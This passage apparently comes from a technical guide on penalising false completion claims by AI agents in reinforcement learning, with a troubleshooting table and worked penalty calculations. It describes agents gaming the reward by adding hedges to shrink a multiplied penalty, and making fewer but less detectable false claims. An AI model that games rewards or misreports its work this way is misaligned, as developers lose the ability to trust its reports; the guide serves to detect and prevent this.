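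| The claim threshold is too low on familiar tasks | The penalty is too small, or GRPO's division has distorted it | Recalculate *P*; divide by a constant |
| The threshold doesn't move with the stated stakes | Training used too few values of ρ or too few wordings | Vary both in training |
| False claims are common only on new kinds of task | The training tasks did not include similar situations | Change the mix of tasks |

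Multiplying the score by a factor below 1 to discourage vague reports can backfire when the score is negative. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains models to write image captions, allows one hedging phrase per 90 words and multiplies the reward by about 0.9 for each extra one. Five extra hedges reduce a reward of 1 to 0.61, but they would also shrink the coding team's penalty for a false claim from 5.3 to 3.2, so an agent could lower its penalty by hedging the claim. Subtracting a fixed amount for each extra hedge avoids this.

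If flags fall but losses don't, and the catch rate is still 60%, the agent may be making fewer false claims, but ones developers are less likely to notice. Suppose *q* has fallen from 0.7 to 0.4. Each false claim then costs $7,320 instead of $3,810, so half as many false claims cause nearly the same total loss. The loss ratio rises to 6.6, and the penalty should rise from 5.3 to 9.9.
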